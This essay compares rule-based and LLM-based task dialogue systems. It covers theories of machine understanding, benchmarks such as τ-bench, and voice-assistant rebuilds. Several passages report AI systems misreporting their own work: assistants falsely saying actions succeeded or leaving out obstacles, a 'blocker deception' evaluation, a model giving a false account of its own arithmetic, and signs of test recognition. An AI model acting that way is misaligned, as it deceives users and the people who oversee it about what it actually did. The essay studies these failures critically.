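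Searle's picture of a person at a desk also hides the scale of the work. Llama 3.1 405B contains about 405 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly two arithmetic operations with each one for every word or piece of a word it generates. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 25,000 years to produce the first word of an answer. This scale is a reason to be wary of intuitions about what such a room would or would not understand. It does not refute Searle, who could reply that following more rules does not produce understanding.

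### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller made a claim about learning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a program cannot learn meaning from text alone:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what the speaker wants to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only the words.
3. Nobody can work out a relation from only one of the things it connects.

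Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting what the person on one island will reply to the person on the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place in the conversation. It handles small talk easily, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when she is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" to real things. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

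Some critics reject the idea that meaning has to lie outside language. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody can point to a Tuesday, for example. Understanding the word largely means knowing that Tuesday follows Monday, comes every seven days and is usually a working day, and text contains plenty of evidence about such relations. The argument is less convincing for "coconut", since someone could know all the word's relations to other words and still be unable to identify a coconut on a shelf. An airline's dates, fares and refund rules are more like Tuesday, because understanding them largely means knowing how they relate to other concepts.

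The premise about training data no longer describes the leading LLMs, which developers also train on images, people's judgements of their answers and the results of actions. Bender and Koller accepted that such additions could teach some meaning, as could program code that comes with tests showing what it should do. So even if their argument is sound, it does not rule out that an assistant trained on the results of its tool calls has learned some meaning.

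### Evidence from inside the models

If meaning depends on relations among internal concepts, researchers should be able to look for those concepts. The early evidence was mixed. Bender and Koller cite studies that found information about grammar inside BERT, a language model from 2018. They also cite a study in which BERT did very well on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on telltale words, then did no better than guessing when researchers added negated versions of the questions.

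A stronger result came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers as if a disc had been flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network had therefore built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

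In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied how the LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas that contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had not simply stored the answer with the question.

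The same study also gives a reason not to rely on a model's account of itself. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model gave a fluent, plausible but incorrect explanation that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. It had actually used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit.

Such methods still have serious limits in late 2026. The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and nobody has a complete account of how a large model produces its answers. Finding a representation does not show that the model uses it unless researchers also change it and see the model's behaviour change. A model that represents Texas correctly in one answer may not do so in the next. The evidence makes it hard to maintain that LLMs only match surface wording, but it would not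 persuade Searle, who could call the internal representations just more symbols.

### SHRDLU's blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970, was in some ways the opposite of the octopus. It could carry out instructions in a simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, but it could not make small talk. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the program said which block it took "it" to mean, then moved that block.

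SHRDLU's words were connected to objects, and anyone could check the connection by looking at the blocks on the screen. But the objects existed only inside the computer, and Winograd had written the connections by hand, a method that worked because the program's world contained so little.

Winograd later came to doubt that programs of this kind could understand ordinary language. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores gave the example of someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told "yes", because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. What counts as water depends on why the person is asking, and Winograd and Flores argued that no designer can list all such background in advance. They also held that speaking involves taking on commitments, which a program can't do.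 By this account, BlenderBot's promise of a song was not a real commitment.

### Whether filling a frame is understanding

A task-oriented dialogue system descends from SHRDLU but operates in an even smaller world. When it turns "Can I go a day earlier?" into change_flight and 13 May, it connects the traveller's words to a real booking. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what the speaker wants to communicate, which they allow may concern something as abstract as a bank account. The system recovers a small part of what the traveller wants to communicate, which ELIZA never does.

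Calling a correctly filled frame evidence of understanding in the everyday sense is still a stretch. A handwritten rule that looks for "wake me up" also recovers what the user wants. Searle's argument applies to a task-oriented system as much as to a chatbot, since a clerk who knew no English could fill in the frame by following the rules. The designer who chose the slots deserves most of the credit for a correct frame, just as Block's programmers deserve the credit for his machine's wit.

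The difference appears when background matters. Suppose the traveller writes, "Can I go a day earlier? They've moved my father's funeral to the 14th." The frame contains the same intent and date as before. A human agent would realise that a later flight is useless, might look for a bereavement fare and would probably offer condolences. An LLM may do all of this, but its condolences would be no evidence that it had changed the booking. A filled frame is better evidence that a system has got a particular request right, while good conversation can be evidence of wider knowledge that the frame doesn't record.

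### Testing what the system does

A designer does not have to settle any of this to find out whether a system can be trusted with bookings. Shieber distinguished a subject from a task. Finance is a subject, whereas withdrawing money from an account is a task, and testers can score it without asking anyone whether the machine seems human. For the flight change, they could vary the request in several ways:

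- **Rewording.** "Is the 13th possible for less than $50?" should lead to the same price check as the original message.
- **Small changes of meaning.** "A day later" should lead to a different date, and "even if it costs over $50" should remove the limit. BERT failed when researchers made changes of this sort.
- **Correction.** After "No, the 12th", the system should look up a new price and keep the limit.
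- **Unusual requests.** "Can I give my seat to my sister?" should not lead to a choice between window and aisle.

In each case the tester should check the booking as well as the reply. The tester also needs to change the messages between rounds of testing. Shieber warned that narrow tests reward keyword-spotting and similar tricks. A program could pass a fixed list of messages by storing the right response to each, like a very small version of Block's machine.

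## How reliably each design completes a task

When a frame-based system cannot handle a request, the user usually finds out at once, because the system replies "Sorry, I didn't get that" or asks for the date again. This annoys a traveller who wants an earlier flight, but they know the booking hasn't changed. An LLM with tools can produce a sensible reply to almost any message, so users are more likely to think it has completed a task when it hasn't.

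### Visible and invisible errors

| Error | What the traveller might read | When the traveller finds out |
|---|---|---|
| No match | "Sorry, I didn't get that." | Immediately |
| Repeated question | "What day would you like to fly?", for the second time | Immediately |
| Wrong slot value | "You want to fly on the 30th. Is that correct?" | At the confirmation, if they read it |
| Invented policy | "Changes are free within 48 hours of booking." | When the airline charges a fee |
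| False report of an action | "You're all set for the 13th!" | At the airport |
| Omitted obstacle | "I've moved your booking", when only one of two travellers has a seat | At the airport |

Wrong slot values are the most dangerous errors in a frame-based system because later steps use them. LLMs also fill in arguments wrongly, often with no confirmation rule to catch the mistake.

An LLM can invent a policy when the airline's rules are missing from its input. Some airlines do allow free changes soon after booking, so the model is likely to write that this one does, whether or not it's true. False reports of actions arise in much the same way as BlenderBot's promise of a song. Nothing in the basic design stops the model from writing "you're all set" without a successful tool call.

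The newest models still sometimes fail to report obstacles. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

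These tests did not involve customer service, so they are only indirect evidence about bookings. The rate of omissions in them may also differ from the rate in ordinary use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

### Success, cost and satisfaction

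A system's task success rate doesn't measure how much effort the conversation takes the user, so a system that changes a flight after asking 25 questions scores the same as one that asks two.

Walker and Litman, in *PARADISE*, a framework from 1997, combined success and cost in one score:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or of times the user interrupts. N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below the average, so that turns and seconds are on the same scale. The success measure corrects for lucky guesses:

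κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of slot values that the system got right, and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. A system that is right 90% of the time has a κ of 0.80 if chance would give 50%, and 0.89 if chance would give 10%. Designers can therefore use κ to compare systems whose tasks differ in difficulty.

The weights α and wᵢ come from surveys. Users rate their satisfaction after talking to the system, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings. Suppose it gives success a weight of 0.5 and the number of turns a weight of 0.2. A designer is considering explicit confirmation, which would raise success by half a standard deviation and the number of turns by one. The change in the score would be

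0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.05

so the extra questions would be just worth asking.

*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of the PARADISE framework on three telephone-era systems, which handled email, voice dialling and train timetables. Researchers fitted the weights on one system and used them to predict user satisfaction with another. The predictions were much better for the train system than for the dialling system. PARADISE also did not distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use it mainly as a reference point for newer methods.

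The regression will also underestimate how much real success matters to satisfaction, because user ratings miss errors that travellers have not yet noticed, such as a false confirmation. This problem is more serious for LLMs than it was for the systems of 1997.

### Eight successes in a row

An average success rate also hides how consistent a system is. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that a system completes the same task in all of k independent attempts. If a system attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

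pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a task with nine successes in ten attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.80.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Another system always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is higher:

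(1⁸ + 0.8⁸) / 2 ≈ 0.58

The mixed system would also be more useful to an airline, which could send the unreliable kinds of request to staff. If every kind of request failed one time in ten, the airline would have no obvious group to send.

Programmers often use a more lenient score, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for code, because a programmer can run several versions and keep the one that works, but an airline can't change a customer's booking eight times and keep the best result.

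A frame-based system with a handwritten policy will either pass all eight attempts or fail all eight if NLU returns the same record each time. This consistency makes its failures easier to find but doesn't make them less frequent.

### τ-bench's customers, policies and databases

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It tests whether an LLM with tools can handle requests to an online shop or an airline. The airline version has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, and the shop version has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks.

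A task works as follows:

1. The model under test receives a policy document and a set of tools. Some tools only look things up, and others change the database.
2. A second LLM plays the customer. It has private instructions about who the customer is and what they want, written so that the policy allows only one correct outcome.
3. The two models exchange messages, and the model under test can call tools at any point.
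4. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct one. It also checks that the replies contain any information the customer needed.

In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy may not allow both a return and an exchange, in which case the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the model must return only the bottle and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. In an airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the model must refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

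Checking the database catches false reports of actions, because telling a customer that a reservation was moved doesn't change the record. But it misses some rule-breaking. Yao and colleagues note that a model could return an item without the customer's explicit agreement and still pass if the customer wanted the return. An airline's confirmation rule is meant to prevent this mistake.

The 2024 scores are now of historical interest:

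| Model | Shop tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. With the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, it would have scored only 2%. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, like the mixed system above.

Yao and colleagues read 40 conversations in which GPT-4o had failed a shop task. In four, the customer's instructions were at fault. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information. For example, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one with an AC adapter, and the model chose the wrong lamp from the stock list. In another 25%, the model made a wrong decision, such as exchanging one item immediately when the customer wanted to exchange two and the policy allowed only one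 exchange per order. In the remaining 19%, it did only part of the job. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the model stopped after checking one.

A customer could easily have missed many of these errors during the conversation. For instance, the exchange of the first item went through normally, and the problem appeared only when the second item could not be exchanged.

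Another experiment removed the policy document to test how much the models used it. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that the model had mostly relied on common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are less predictable, its score fell by 22.4 points, to 10.8%. A model can write equally confident replies whether it relies on common sense or on the airline's actual rules.

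### Newer tests and scores

The best LLMs have since come close to completing all the shop tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 91.9% in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a ranking from August. It failed about nine of the 115 tasks, and some of those failures may be due to errors in the test. The latest release of τ²-bench, a successor, contains more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026).

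An average score of 91.9% doesn't show how consistently the model completes each task. If it had a 91.9% chance of passing each task, its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight attempts, would be 51%. If it always failed the same few tasks and always passed the rest, its pass^8 would be 91.9%.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, adds a telecoms company whose customers have tools of their own. The model has to guide the customer through some of the steps, much as support staff talk a caller through fixing a phone. Models did significantly worse when they had to work through a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

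*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank with about 700 interlinked policy documents. The model has to find the relevant rules before it can apply them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published results on the bank's 97 tasks are around 25%. Even when the instructions already included the necessary documents, the best models reached only about 40%, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Most real companies resemble the bank more than the shop, because their rules are usually spread over many documents that a model never saw in training.

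Two other websites track the newer tests, Codesota's *tau2 bench* and LLM Stats' *tau3 bench* (2026). The highest figures they and the other sources give are:

| Test | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | AnotherWrapper, August 2026 |
| τ²-bench | 89.7% | GLM-5 | Codesota, 2026 |
| τ³-bench | 72.9% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, best of four listed | LLM Stats, June 2026 |
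| Bank | about 25% | best published results | *Learning on the Job*, July 2026 |

The figures that have dates all predate GPT-6.2, so current models may do better. The rows are also hard to compare. GLM-5 scores 89.7% in Codesota's list but 63.2% in Steel.dev's, which appears to cover a newer mix of tasks. Steel.dev's *tau bench* warns that the instructions, the tool descriptions, the model that plays the customer and the number of attempts can all change a score.

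An agent can also score high because it has already been shown some of the test tasks. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. They later stopped adding new models so they could work on measuring reliability. They report consistency, predictability, robustness and safety separately from accuracy on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, their version with a selected set of tasks.

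### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The traveller's message to the airline gives the date and the price limit together. Many people would give one, wait for a reply and then add the other. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much splitting a request this way affects LLMs.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was a math problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and needs 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his hourly rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours instead of the correct five.

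Another LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As a check, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a list. The results for one of the six kinds of task, writing commands for other software, are the most relevant to bookings:

| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 97.1% | 65.0% |
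| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The models did as well with the list as with the original, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Across 15 models, Laban and Hayashi found an overall drop of 25 percentage points, from 90% to 65%. The average relative drop across all six kinds of task was 39%.

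Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Each model attempted each instruction ten times. The researchers defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the pieces arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. A model typically scored 50 points higher in its best run on an instruction than in its worst.

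Laban and Hayashi identified four causes. The models proposed complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers, even wrong ones. They gave too much weight to the first and last turns over the middle ones. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

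Even with the randomness in word choice at its lowest setting, the gap between good and bad runs was still around 30 points. Repetition helped somewhat. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the pieces of the instruction were spread across messages, 65.3% when each message repeated all the earlier pieces, and 76.6% when one last message repeated everything. It scored 93.0% with the original instruction.

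A frame-based system avoids premature answers because its policy asks about any required slot that is still empty. Its dialogue state records what the user has already said, so it serves the same purpose as the repeated messages. But someone has to define the slots in advance, which is practical for changing flights but much less practical for writing code or summarising documents, two of the other tasks in the study.

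The set-up was artificial, since few people reveal exactly one fact per message. But in a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. In other ways the simulation made the task easier, because the user always supplied every fact in the end and the model could try several times, with the conversation stopping as soon as it gave a correct answer.

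All 15 models are now outdated, and nobody seems to have published a replication on newer ones, so the drop may be much smaller today. At least one cause remained in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and its competitors answered most vague requests without asking for the missing facts.

### Simulated users and real ones

τ-bench and Laban and Hayashi's study both used LLMs in place of customers. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, tested how closely such simulations resemble people. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked an LLM for help with planning trips, meals, gifts or learning a skill. They also generated 1,856 conversations in which an LLM played the user.

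| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Words or pieces of words per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| Polite tone | 5% | 99.8% |
| Only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |

The simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated the level of detail in the answers at 1.997 on average. Human annotators who assessed the same conversations gave 1.873, and the people who had held their own conversations gave 1.651.

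People reported more hallucinations (false or unfounded statements by the assistant) in their own conversations than annotators found in simulated ones. They asked for more specific things, such as weather forecasts and web links, which assistants often got wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because different people judged the two sets of conversations and the real users talked to a wider range of models.

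For customer-service tests, the biggest concern is how much the simulated users wrote at once. If people spread the same information over more and shorter messages, and LLMs do worse when information arrives in pieces, tests with simulated users may overstate how well a system will do with real customers. The study is limited evidence for this, since planning a holiday is much more open-ended than returning a water bottle. τ-bench's instructions can also specify the simulated user's manner, such as "in debt and sad today, but very brief" for the customer with the water bottle.

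*CAST* (2026) tested models on τ-trait, a version of τ-bench in which the simulated customers have different personas. τ-trait has 218 tasks and adds telecoms and remote healthcare to the shop and the airline.

### The missing comparison

No benchmark compares a frame-based system with an LLM on the same live traffic. The experiment by Bolshinsky and colleagues, with and without an intent label, comes closest in some respects, but it scored written replies to fixed sets of requests. They also describe InstructTODS, a GPT-4 system from 2023 whose replies human raters often found more helpful and natural than those of a fully trained system with separate parts. Neither result shows which type of system more often gets customers the right booking. τ-bench does check the booking, but its published rankings only compare LLMs with each other.

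An airline could compare the two systems by assigning customers to them at random and checking each booking afterwards. It would have to count correct changes, wrong changes and transfers to staff separately. Suppose, out of 1,000 requests each, the frame-based system completes 700 correctly, transfers 290 and gets 10 wrong, while the LLM completes 880 correctly, transfers 50 and gets 70 wrong. The LLM has the higher success rate and saves 240 transfers, but it makes 60 more wrong changes. It is the better choice only if a wrong change costs the airline and its customers less than four times as much as a transfer.

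## Letting a language model talk while fixed rules act

Amazon, Google and Apple have all rebuilt their voice assistants around LLMs. They carried out much of the change in public, on devices people already relied on for alarms and lighting. An airline, by contrast, could first try a new booking system on a small share of its customers.

### From matching commands to writing them

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 with about 13 skills. Like the older Siri, it matched each request to an intent and filled in the slots. Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of an article from The Verge, quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech calling such assistants "template matchers". For example, the name of a station should follow "play radio". His description simplifies a little, since Amazon also trained statistical models to recognise intents, but users still had to learn which phrases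 worked.

Staff also wrote the replies in advance. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Amazon's vice president for Alexa recalls a team of comedy writers who built a database of jokes and responses. Alexa had a prepared answer to marriage proposals. When it had no answer to a request, it said so.

Alexa+, the LLM version, became available to some users in March 2025 and to everyone in the United States in February 2026, according to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026). It uses more than 70 models. Luu Tran, one of its engineers, explained how it handles a request in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The example was a dog owner who wants to know if Daisy hasn't been fed by noon:

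1. An LLM chooses an "expert", the software responsible for one kind of task. Reminders, notifications and the calendar could all plausibly handle this request. Tran considers this the most important step, because a wrong choice is very hard to put right later.
2. The LLM chooses one of the functions that the expert offers, such as creating a reminder.
3. It fills in the function's arguments, here the time, the condition to check, how often to check it and the message to send.

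The result is a tool call, and a mistake at any step spoils it.

Tran's team tried to raise accuracy by adding examples of correct calls to the model's instructions. This helped at first, but accuracy fell as the examples piled up and began to contradict one another. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon. For example, a list of the lights in the house helped the model turn on the right one but made it worse at playing music.

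Speed was another problem, because people expect a light to come on almost at once. One remedy was to let a small, fast model choose the expert while a larger model worked on the same choice. If the two disagreed, the system discarded the small model's answer. This is safe only if the system can undo whatever it has started. Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", skip the LLM because they don't need one.

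### Alarms, lights and routines

The new assistants are better at handling loosely worded requests. When The Verge's reviewer told Alexa+ "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it adjusted the lights and the thermostat. Consumer Reports found it "a much better assistant" than its predecessor, though far from perfect.

Simple commands became less dependable. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* quotes a New York Times review in which Kevin Roose found Alexa+ "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". For example, it ignored requests to cancel an alarm. Users of Gemini for Home, Google's equivalent, had similar trouble. TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?* cites a Reddit user who said their device could no longer set alarms or control lights. PiunikaWeb (2026) relayed a report that the command "turn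 off kitchen lights" had turned on the bedroom television.

The Verge's reviewer found it much easier to set up a routine, which is a stored sequence of actions, by talking to Alexa+ than by using the app. But Alexa+ often failed to run an existing routine for making coffee, and gave a different explanation almost every time. In SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, a reviewer asked Gemini for a routine that would set a lamp to warm white whenever the television was on. Google had removed colour settings from new routines, but Gemini created the routine anyway, with an error in it, and didn't mention the problem.

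Google has worked on these faults. Its release notes (Google, 2026) list changes in April to make routines run more consistently. In May, it fixed a fault that confused AM and PM in alarms and made Gemini less likely to say wrongly that it couldn't do something. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* reported that complaints about alarms, automations and device controls continued despite updates. The reviewer in Android Authority's *Google Assistant ruined my smart home setup — but Gemini just saved it* (2026) was happier with Gemini, having nearly left Google's system because the old assistant was so unreliable.

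### Pogue's 135 tasks

In August 2026 the technology reviewer David Pogue, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, many from Amazon's own list of things to try. Alexa+ got about half right. Calendar requests, such as moving a board meeting to Friday at 3 p.m., worked flawlessly, and ordering an Uber by voice went well.

When Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played a different tune. It apologised, said it was now playing "Take Five", and played another wrong one. On the third attempt nothing played, but Alexa+ said "the song should be playing now". Hours later Pogue discovered why. Alexa+ had treated a paid Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't let users pick individual songs. It also said it had made a new playlist on Spotify, although it can only make playlists on Amazon Music.

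A reviewer for Fortune (2025) had received the same kind of false report a year earlier, when Alexa+ said Spotify was playing and it wasn't. In both cases, ordinary software could have checked the account or the player before the assistant spoke.

Another failure came at a step that required very little language understanding. Alexa+ asked when Pogue needed a plumber and displayed four possible answers, including "ASAP". Pogue said "ASAP", and Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." A frame-based system would have compared the sound with the four permitted values and probably picked the right one.

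Amazon told Pogue that the review did "not reflect the experience most customers are having". It said it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others, but didn't specify which. One of Pogue's failed requests was to announce in a fun way that a pizza was ready. Amazon's staff suggested beginning with the word "announce", though having to learn the right phrase had also been a requirement of the old Alexa. When Pogue tried this, Alexa+ just played back a recording of Pogue's voice.

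### The rebuilt Siri

Apple released Siri AI, an LLM-based assistant, with iOS 27 in September 2026. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had once planned to combine Siri's existing fixed logic with a generative model, but scrapped the first attempt and started again.

Reviewers who tried early versions of the new Siri were mostly positive. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was satisfied on all the main points after a month of use. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri", and Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it "practical but plain". Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that Pogue has since given it 125 requests. These can't be quite the same requests as the 135 for Alexa+, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

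None of these reviews is a controlled comparison of the old and new designs. Reviewers chose their own requests, used their own accounts and tested products that changed every few weeks. People are also more likely to post about an alarm that fails than one that works. With 135 tasks, chance would shift Pogue's score by only about eight percentage points either way, but a list with more calendar requests and fewer music requests could have shifted it much further. A fair test would give both versions of an assistant the same requests on the same devices, several times each.

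### Checking the flight change before it happens

The reviews suggest dividing the work between LLMs, which are good at working out what "dimmer in here and warmer" means, and ordinary software, which is good at doing the same thing every time. In a hybrid design, an LLM interprets the request and fixed program logic determines whether to carry it out.

Suppose the traveller has asked to fly a day earlier for under $50, and the LLM has written the tool call for the change, with the new date and the price limit. In the simplest LLM design, this is a command, and the booking software carries it out. In a hybrid it is only a proposal. A separate program runs a series of checks first:

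1. **Form.** Does the function exist, and is every argument of the right type? The program rejects 31 June or a price in words.
2. **Identity.** Does booking K7PQ2M belong to the person who has logged in? The program takes this from the login record. Someone who types "I'm her husband, she said it's fine" may persuade the LLM, but the message has no effect on the login.
3. **Permission.** Does the fare allow changes, is there still time to make one, and may this person make it for everyone on the booking?
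4. **Fee limit.** The program looks up the price itself and compares it with the limit.
5. **Agreement.** The program displays the date and the price, and waits for the traveller to approve them. It stores exactly what the traveller approved. If the LLM later submits a different date, the approval doesn't apply and the program asks again.

The booking changes only after that. The system reports the result with a prepared sentence, as the older systems did, so the LLM can chat about the weather in Seattle but doesn't write the confirmation.

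Fixed-rule checks are easy to test because the same proposal, login and price always lead to the same decision. They also resist clever wording because the program that decides never processes the conversation.

### Where designers put the fixed rules

Home Assistant, free software for controlling a home, tries its fixed commands before using an LLM. Its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that the original assistant handles "Turn on the kitchen light" without AI. By default, only requests that this assistant can't interpret, such as "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?", go to an LLM. This keeps common commands fast and predictable. The two parts share recent commands, so after "Add milk to my shopping list", a user can say just "Add rice" and the LLM can add it to the same list. However, an LLM still interprets the difficult requests, which may need checking most.

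In CALM, a design from the software company Rasa, the LLM interprets every message but can output only commands from a short list, which includes starting a task, setting a slot, cancelling and asking for clarification. Designers write each task as a "flow", a sequence of questions, conditions and actions that the program follows. For the flight change, the LLM would start the flow and set the date. If the traveller wrote "No, the 12th", it would set the date again. If the traveller broke off to ask about baggage, it would start a baggage flow, and the program would return to the flight change afterwards. The program decides what happens next in a flow, so the LLM can't skip the price check. The replies are also prepared text by default, though designers can have an LLM reword them.

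Salesforce added fixed rules to Agentforce, its product for building customer-service agents, after launching it in 2024 with an LLM that chose actions by following written instructions. The Information reported in December 2025 that an agent used by Vivint, a home-security company, sometimes failed to send a customer survey despite instructions to send one after every conversation. Vivint and Salesforce solved this with a fixed trigger. Salesforce has also introduced Agent Script, a language in which designers can write conditions and sequences that the agent must follow, while leaving other choices to the LLM.

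Banks have been more cautious. Bank of America introduced its assistant, Erica, in 2018, and in 2025 it still said Erica used older language-processing methods rather than a generative model. Erica identifies what a customer wants and selects from responses the bank has prepared, which keeps it from inventing a fee but also limits it to requests the bank has anticipated.

Fargo, the Wells Fargo assistant, uses an LLM for a very narrow job. The bank's technology chief, Chintan Mehta, described the process to VentureBeat in 2025. The bank's own systems turn speech into text and remove personal details. A Google model then takes the remaining text and returns the intent and the slots. The bank's software does everything else, including looking up accounts and moving money. Mehta reported more than 245 million interactions in 2024, though this figure doesn't measure how often Fargo got things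 right.

### Hewitt's gatekeeper

Few published studies measure what such checks catch. For *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built a home voice assistant that runs entirely on a local computer. One model transcribes the speech, then an LLM, Qwen2.5 14B, writes the new device settings and a one-sentence explanation. A "gatekeeper", an ordinary program, checks the settings against a list of every device in the home and the values each one accepts. Heating, for example, can be set from 14 to 35 degrees in half-degree steps. The gatekeeper can approve one setting and block another in the same request.

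Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to the system, for a simulated home with 24 devices. The gatekeeper blocked something in 35 of them, about 9%:

| What the gatekeeper blocked | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A value that the device doesn't accept | 16 | "Locked" for a window that can only be open or closed |
| A setting that doesn't exist | 12 | "Pause" on a smart speaker |
| A number outside the permitted range | 5 | Air conditioning at 95 degrees |
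| A device that doesn't exist | 2 | A window in a guest room |

Not all of these were the LLM's mistakes. In the 95-degree case, the person had asked for 95, perhaps thinking in Fahrenheit. The gatekeeper correctly blocked the request, but a good assistant would also have asked what the person meant.

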